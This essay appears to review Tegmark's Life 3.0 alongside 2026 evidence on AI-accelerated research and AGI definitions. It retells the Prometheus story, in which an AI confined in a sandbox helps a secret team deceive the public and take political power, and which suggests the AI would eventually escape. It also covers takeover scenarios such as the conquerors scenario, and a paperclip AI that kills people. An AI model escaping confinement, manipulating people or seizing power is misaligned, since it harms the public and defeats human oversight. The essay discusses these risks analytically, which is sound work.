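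The argument assumes that machines will become better than people at this work, which is much easier to believe now than it was in 1965. It also assumes that their owners will let them do it, and that chips, electricity and time for experiments won't run short. Its most doubtful assumption is that each improvement will make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder.

Good's argument shows that machines could improve themselves, but not whether their gains would shrink or grow with each redesign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine's first redesign raises its ability by 10 points. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If each adds 10 per cent more than the one before, the first ten add about 159 points, and the total keeps growing.

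Computing power could also hold them back, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI multiplies the labour by ten while computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast requires ten times as much labour and computing power.

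### Evidence from late 2026

AI now does part of what Good described. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up research at that AI company. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration there to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share below half after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have given its faster researchers. Outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is right. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

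Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's study that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, and adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

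Good's argument depends on whether AI self-improvement compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises the total research effort and so produces more capable AI. An explosion requires this loop to keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson found the link between AI capability and research labour much stronger than expected. The extra labour had also roughly doubled the speed of research without a shortage of computing power. This rules out the most pessimistic views, though a shortage could still come later. Davidson now considers an explosion more likely, but "far from inevitable".

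OpenAI published further evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports its models' pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. METR's analysis of these data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), covers 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

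Such a break could be the start of an intelligence explosion, but it could also have other causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power could have arrived together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it and expects progress to keep accelerating.

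Loss also misses much of what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of capability show no break like the one in the loss data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

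A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, raises a harder problem for Good's argument. On one of those indexes, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each then held steady. The companies may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Compounding would not produce a single jump followed by a straight line. The strongest evidence for an intelligence explosion would be repeated accelerations at a company whose computing power was not growing.

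### A score for AGI

In October 2025 Tegmark and 32 co-authors published a more measurable definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) reserves the term for an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It explicitly rejects the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults as the standard. The bar therefore falls between the typical person and the best person at each task. The definition also leaves out physical skills.

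The tests come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. Each of ten abilities contributes up to 10 per cent of the total.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
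| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning from recent experience, for example by remembering a story or a user's corrections. Both models scored zero on it. These scores are more than a year old and do not show how the models of late 2026 would do.

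A fixed list of tests makes the definition usable, but the definition then no longer covers "any" cognitive task. A system could score 100 per cent and still be worse than people at a cognitive task that is not on the list.

Adding up the scores can also hide a missing ability. A system that is perfect at nine abilities but has no long-term memory storage scores 90 per cent, the same as a system that reaches 90 per cent of the required level in all ten, although the first could never learn a new job. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes averages that penalise such gaps. One of them, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which gives the first system zero and the second 90 per cent. Fourati's final measure combines a range of averages, from the ordinary one to some that penalise gaps more than the geometric mean does. On this measure,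 GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

Fourati's measure has the opposite fault, because a modest gain in one ability can raise the score too much. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from nothing to 30 per cent of the adult level, its ordinary score would rise by only three points, but its score under Fourati's formula would rise from 24 to roughly 55 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues also have a good reply to the objection. They equate AGI only with a score of 100 per cent, which no system can reach while it lacks an ability. The choice of average therefore affects how close GPT-5 seems to AGI, but not the definition of AGI.

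### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era and said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." AGI Society notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept.

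Marcus, an author of *A Definition of AGI*, accused Huang of offering no evidence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts that AGI is here and replies to Marcus that several of his ten preferred test tasks look more like superintelligence. Much of this disagreement is about which humans to compare Astra with.

The closest thing to a test against typical people is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. About 500 members of the public tried the games first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96 per cent of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. Astra scored 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, but 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The first set-up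 seems the fairer comparison, since people don't forget their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that an AGI should succeed in both, and does not call Astra AGI.

AGI Society checks Astra against many other proposed tests of AGI and finds that none is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The low scores do not by themselves show that Astra falls short of AGI, because Tegmark's definition depends on how well people would do on the same tasks. Nobody has tested Astra directly on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

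Two weaknesses count more heavily against it. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Competent professionals finish much longer jobs more reliably. Astra also invents useful notation for each game and then discards it, so it doesn't build on its experience from one task to the next as people do.

| Reading of Tegmark's wording | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
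|---|---|---|
| As good as a typical person at most cognitive tasks | Yes | It beats typical people at unfamiliar games as well as at mathematics |
| As good as a typical person at every cognitive task | Probably not | It does not accumulate what it learns |
| As good as a typical practitioner at most cognitive tasks | Undecided | Few of the published scores compare it with working professionals |
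| As good as the best person at every cognitive task | No | It is too unreliable on long tasks |
| Better than people at all goals | No | The goals include physical work, and some allow only a tie |
| Superintelligence | No | It is far ahead of people in some fields but not in general |

The first row is a reasonable defence of Brockman and Huang, although it replaces "any" with "most". The book's wording supports them only if "humans" means typical people and if learning over weeks or months does not count as a cognitive task. The second condition is hard to accept because Tegmark makes learning part of general intelligence.

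Astra's speed brings it closer to superintelligence than its range of skills does. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, but faster. OpenAI's most striking result of those weeks was a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That result doesn't count towards Astra's case, because a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

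## The Prometheus story, the twelve futures and the book's reception

Tegmark opens the book with a short story in which a few people take over the world with the help of a superintelligent AI. Nautilus reprinted it as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, has secretly built an AI called Prometheus. Prometheus is far behind people in many areas, such as social skills, but almost as good as its makers at programming AI systems. The team chose this speciality because it accepts Good's argument that machines could design better machines. Like many physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb, the team is also motivated by the belief that someone less idealistic will otherwise succeed first.

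### From a Friday morning to a world government

At nine on a Friday morning, the team sets Prometheus to work on its own code. Prometheus has no internet connection, only a stored copy of much of the web. It programs slightly worse than the team but vastly faster, and completes its first redesign by ten. By two in the afternoon, version 5.0 has far exceeded the team's benchmarks. Tegmark assumes that better software alone can take a machine past human level within hours, on computers the team already has. This is a strong assumption, because computing power limits research.

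That night the team starts earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus can handle about half the kinds of task. Every dollar spent on rented computers brings in more than two, usually after eight hours, so the team's money grows about eightfold a day. At that rate, about $18,000 on Friday evening would yield a million dollars' profit on Sunday, which fits the story's timetable. The plan depends on nobody noticing that thousands of workers are fictitious, and a million dollars a day is the most the team can earn without attracting attention.

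Computer games would pay more, but a security specialist on the team objects. A game needs full access to the player's computer, so code that Prometheus wrote for one might spread itself online. The Mechanical Turk programs run inside a sealed, simulated computer called Pandora's Box. For transcription, one audio file goes in, one text document comes out, and the box then erases its memory. The team considers films safe too, because people can watch and understand them. Prometheus finishes its first film, an animated comedy, by Sunday night. The team's streaming company overtakes Netflix after two months and takes in over $100 million a day after three. The business depends on viewers enjoying machine-made films and believing that they come from independent producers in places few journalists visit.

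The team next uses Prometheus to develop new technology. They refuse to let it control robots, so it writes research reports, which the team presents to hired engineers as the work of colleagues at other sites. Within two years the engineers are building the world's best computer hardware, all of it for Prometheus. Companies the team secretly owns sell new batteries, solar panels and medicines, and their robots gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport and farming. Tegmark assumes that Prometheus can skip most of the trial and error of ordinary research, so the main delay is teaching people what to build.

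The team uses the profits to move into politics. It launches free news channels, which win viewers' trust with excellent local reporting and, after about two years, begin to influence their views. Companies rehire many displaced workers for community projects. Support grows for seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Most of these weaken national governments, while the companies take over services that governments used to provide. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides with candidates chosen by Prometheus. The companies also found a charity, the Humanitarian Alliance, whose budget eventually dwarfs those of all governments combined. In practice, the charity becomes a world government. Coups and uprisings remove the remaining dictators. The plan works only if no intelligence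 service, tax office or rival company discovers in time who owns what.

The story is meant to show that a superintelligence could bring about a takeover through money and persuasion, without robot soldiers. As the takeover proceeds, polls find most voters pleased with how things are going. The story ends before Tegmark reveals what the Omegas want to do with their power, so readers have to decide what they would want.

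Pandora's Box, one of the Omegas' precautions, stops code from escaping but can't protect them from bad advice, and they come to rely on Prometheus even to decide whom to bribe. According to Impett's review in New Left Review, Tegmark insists that Prometheus would break free sooner or later.

### The twelve aftermath scenarios

The book's fifth chapter describes twelve long-term futures. The table follows Conn's (2017) summary in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, published by the Future of Life Institute. Cyborgs are part human and part machine, and uploads are human minds transferred to computers.

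| Outcome | Scenario | Who is in control | What becomes of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence lives alongside people | Libertarian utopia | No single ruler; property rights keep the peace | They live peacefully beside cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
| | Benevolent dictator | The AI, openly | They live under strict rules that most of them welcome |
| | Protector god | The AI, in hiding | They are happy and feel in control, and many doubt that the AI exists |
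| | Enslaved god | The people who confine the AI | They prosper or suffer, depending on how the controllers use its technology and wealth |
| | Zookeeper | The AI | Some survive, but feel like zoo animals |
| Superintelligence is never built, or an AI blocks it | Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads | They abolish property and have a guaranteed income |
| | Gatekeeper | Mostly people, but one AI prevents any other superintelligence | They have robot helpers slightly less intelligent than themselves, but technology stops advancing |
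| | 1984 | A human surveillance state | They live under constant watch, and the state bans some AI research |
| | Reversion | People | They return to a simpler life in the style of the Amish |
| Humanity dies out | Conquerors | The AI | The AI gets rid of them by a method they don't even understand |
| | Descendants | The AIs | They die out gracefully and regard the AIs as worthy children |
| | Self-destruction | Nobody | They kill themselves off by other means, such as nuclear war or engineered disease |

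The gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose purpose is to prevent the creation of another one while interfering as little as possible. In the self-destruction scenario, humanity dies out before anyone builds a superintelligence, so it is not an AI disaster.

The conquerors and descendants scenarios both end with machines and no people. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson (2017) quotes Tegmark's view that they differ only in how the last human generations are treated. Tegmark also asks how those generations could know that their mechanical children weren't just pretending to share their values. Hanson answers that parents can't be sure of this with human children either. That is true, but parents know a good deal about what human beings are like, and would know much less about a new kind of mind.

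### Two gods

The world of the Omegas is an enslaved god scenario. The few humans who control the AI stay in charge, and everyone else's freedom and welfare depend on them and their successors. In another passage that Hanson quotes, Tegmark warns that if rivals controlled such AIs, whoever thought theirs was the most powerful might be tempted to strike first, in a war that left only one enslaved god. If the AI is conscious, its own welfare matters too, since confining it might be slavery.

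A protector god is an AI that holds power itself and uses it to make people happy, but only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control. This limits how much good it can do. It could lead a researcher to a cure for one disease with a few hints, but curing every disease overnight would reveal its existence, so people would go on dying of illnesses it could have ended. The freedom it preserves is also partly an illusion. A woman might choose her career after a series of coincidences that the AI had arranged. She would feel free, and the career might suit her perfectly, but if she found out, she would have good reason to feel manipulated.

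Most citizens could not tell which of these two worlds they lived in. Voters under the Alliance also feel that they are choosing their own leaders. The main difference is that the Omegas could in principle switch Prometheus off, whereas nobody could switch off a protector god. An enslaved god is therefore safer than a protector god if the AI is more likely than its owners to have bad goals, and less safe if the owners are the greater danger.

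### Competence, not malice

Tegmark thinks the main danger from a superintelligence is that it will be very good at pursuing goals that conflict with ours, not that it will hate us. Undark's *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* recounts his example, taken from Bostrom, of an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI kills people because their atoms can become paper clips. Making it more intelligent would not help, because it would only find better ways to pursue the same goal.

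In the October 2026 interview covered by InternetUA, Tegmark compared people's possible future with how we treat animals. We keep horses because they are useful or because we like them, but we destroy ants that get in our way. He imagined robots deciding to cover California with data centres. If residents tried to stop them from demolishing houses, the robots might see the residents as an obstacle and justify their response as self-defence.

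To avoid this, a machine has to learn our goals, adopt them as its own and retain them while it redesigns itself. It could learn our goals without adopting them, as a con artist can understand a victim's wishes perfectly without sharing them. Retaining the goals may be the hardest part. Tegmark points out, in a passage quoted by Hanson, that people don't always keep their childhood goals as they grow up. He says that nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving AI that is certain to keep human-friendly goals, or whether it is possible. People would also have to decide whose goals the machine should have.

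The phrase "competence, not malice" describes the machine's motives but not its owners'. A perfectly obedient AI would be terrible in the hands of a cruel government, a danger Tegmark also takes seriously. *When Machines Run Amok* (Rose, 2017), a Wall Street Journal review, describes Tegmark's warning about bumblebee-sized drones that could hunt down particular people or whole categories of people.

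### The reader survey

Tegmark invited readers to say which future they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. They could say whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, whether life should spread into space, and which of the twelve scenarios they liked best.

The sample was large, but the respondents were volunteers who came to the website of an institute concerned with AI risk to take a survey tied to a book about AI. If half the public wanted superintelligence, and those people were three times as likely as the other half to take part, the survey would show 75 per cent support however many people answered. A random sample of the same size would be accurate to within about one percentage point. The results can show what interested readers think, and perhaps start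 a discussion, but they can't be treated as a measure of public opinion.

A later poll is better evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a national survey of 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning on this subject, and respondents read its short descriptions of the technology before answering, which may have influenced them.

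### The reviews

The book spent two weeks on the New York Times hardcover non-fiction bestseller list. Barack Obama named it one of his favourite books of 2018, and Elon Musk, a donor to Tegmark's institute, called it "worth reading".

Many reviewers also liked the book. In Undark, the science journalist Dan Falk praised its thorough account of consciousness and found it more grounded than Tegmark's previous book, which argued for multiple universes. Falk also valued its attention to practical problems, such as whether a defendant convicted by a "robojudge" has a right to a proper explanation. In a Physics Today review, *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, Keating (2018) found the case for acting early persuasive, since people can't count on learning from their mistakes with superintelligence as they have with other technologies. Keating complained of too much praise for Musk and too many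 plugs for the institute. He also asked what would happen if two AIs fought over scarce resources. Tegmark does discuss this, and doubts that a balance of power between superintelligences would last.

Rose called the book "lucid and engaging" but wrote that the whole exercise of presenting scenarios seems divorced from reality, because Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of them. Tegmark's answer is that we should ask what we want to happen and try to create it, instead of asking what will happen as if the future were already settled. Rose found this noble but a little naive, especially as the website for the debate was full of promotion for the book.

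Rose is partly unfair, since Tegmark does argue against some scenarios, such as those with rival enslaved gods or descendants who might be pretending. But choosing a future takes more than knowing what we want. Someone who prefers the libertarian utopia also needs to know why superintelligences would keep respecting human property, and how likely that is. The book discusses such questions but gives no estimates.

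Hanson doubts the opening story for a different reason. Technology has mostly advanced gradually, and leading teams have seldom been far ahead of their rivals. In the story, though, Prometheus becomes superhuman at its main task within five hours, and no other team comes close for years. Hanson thinks this would require a simple, undiscovered design that made a machine better at everything at once, and finds little argument for one in the book beyond Tegmark's suspicion that it exists. Hanson adds that people mostly learn specific skills and are bad at transferring them. Tegmark can reply that the story illustrates only one possibility. In a later chapter he considers slower progress and worlds with several powerful AIs, and admits how little anyone knows.

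The evidence since then is mixed. AI research at both Anthropic and OpenAI was speeding up in 2026, and neither company was far ahead of the other, much as Hanson would have expected. But Hanson seems to have underestimated how much a single general method could do. The same basic training gives a language model some skill in law, programming and poetry, although the training takes enormous amounts of data and hardware.

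Publishers Weekly noticed a tension in Tegmark's position: he calls for strong controls on AI while conceding that controlling a godlike machine would be almost impossible. The magazine called the book an "exhilarating, demoralizing primer"; Penguin Random House, the publisher, quotes only the first adjective. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Tegmark, Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark writes that humans would have great influence over an AI civilisation, but would exert it when they created the AI, much as parents can shape a child whom they will not be able to command as an adult. This removes the contradiction but makes success depend on getting the AI's goals right beforehand. By Tegmark's account nobody knows how to do that, so the natural conclusion is that nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

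Kirkus Reviews called Tegmark's solutions to mass unemployment "a stretch" without explaining why, but other reviewers suggest reasons. Tegmark's simplest solution is a basic income, a monthly payment to everyone without conditions. Hanson asks which level of government would pay it, and whether that government could tax the assets that kept their value once machines did most of the work. A country whose workers lost their jobs to machines owned abroad might have little to tax. In his Nature review, *Artificial intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Stuart Russell found Tegmark's analysis of jobs compelling but asked what kind of economy we should aim for when machines do most of what we now call work.

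According to Tegmark, the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4 per cent of the world's income before Prometheus, so doubling their incomes would cost another 4 per cent. The difficulty is getting the owners of the machines to pay. In the story, the Omegas pay willingly because it wins them votes.

Impett complains that the book contains more detail about the Milky Way than about how machine learning works, let alone its role in global capitalism. The Prometheus story does show how a company could turn a technical lead into a monopoly and then into political power. But the Omegas keep most of their companies off the stock market because they think shareholders would block spending on community projects. This frees them from the pressure for profit that real AI companies face, which somewhat supports Impett's point about capitalism. He also says that Tegmark dismisses the practical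 difficulties of building a superintelligence and recognises no limits except the laws of physics. Tegmark can answer that physical limits are the right ones for a chapter about the next billion years. However, they are much less useful for predicting what engineers can build within twenty years.

Other critics thought superintelligence was the wrong subject. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, writes that the book focuses mostly on ways in which a superintelligence might be horrible to us. This description doesn't fit the twelve scenarios very well, since people fare badly under a superintelligence in only a few of them and several others have no superintelligence. Dihal would also rather see more attention to present problems such as algorithmic injustice. Tegmark does discuss biased court software, though most of the book looks much further ahead.

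### From a conversation to a campaign

In 2017 Tegmark presented himself mainly as the host of a discussion. He told Science Friday that whether to worry about AI, and what exactly would happen, were not the most interesting questions. His institute gradually took a firmer position. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

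In February 2026, during a dispute over the military use of AI, Tegmark said that people's safety and basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy, and that lawmakers should set limits. In September, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported on his visit to Washington, where he wanted an "FDA for AI". The US Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines only after their makers have shown that they are safe and effective. A similar agency for AI would not need to ban superintelligence by name, because developers could not release it without showing that it was safe.

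Others were going further by then. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described bills in the United States and Britain that would ban the technology. Later in September, after world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to build it, Tegmark's colleague Anthony Aguirre welcomed their words in *Statement* (2026) but asked for practical solutions. By December the Future of Life Institute had "Fighting for a human future" at the top of its website.

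With the campaign, Tegmark has answered Rose's complaint that he would not take sides. He now opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, which rules out every scenario that depends on it, at least for the time being. He has also partly answered the charge of naivety by asking legislators to act instead of asking readers to vote on a website. But he still hasn't said which of the remaining futures he prefers, or shown that it could last.

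Tegmark is now campaigning for a future that isn't among the book's twelve. He wants democratic governments to use ordinary regulation to hold back superintelligence unless developers can prove it safe. In the book, a gatekeeper AI prevents superintelligence, or people avoid it by living in a surveillance state, giving up modern technology, abolishing property or destroying themselves. His proposal seems more attractive than any of those five futures, but he would have to explain how governments could enforce it worldwide without the surveillance of the book's "1984" scenario.
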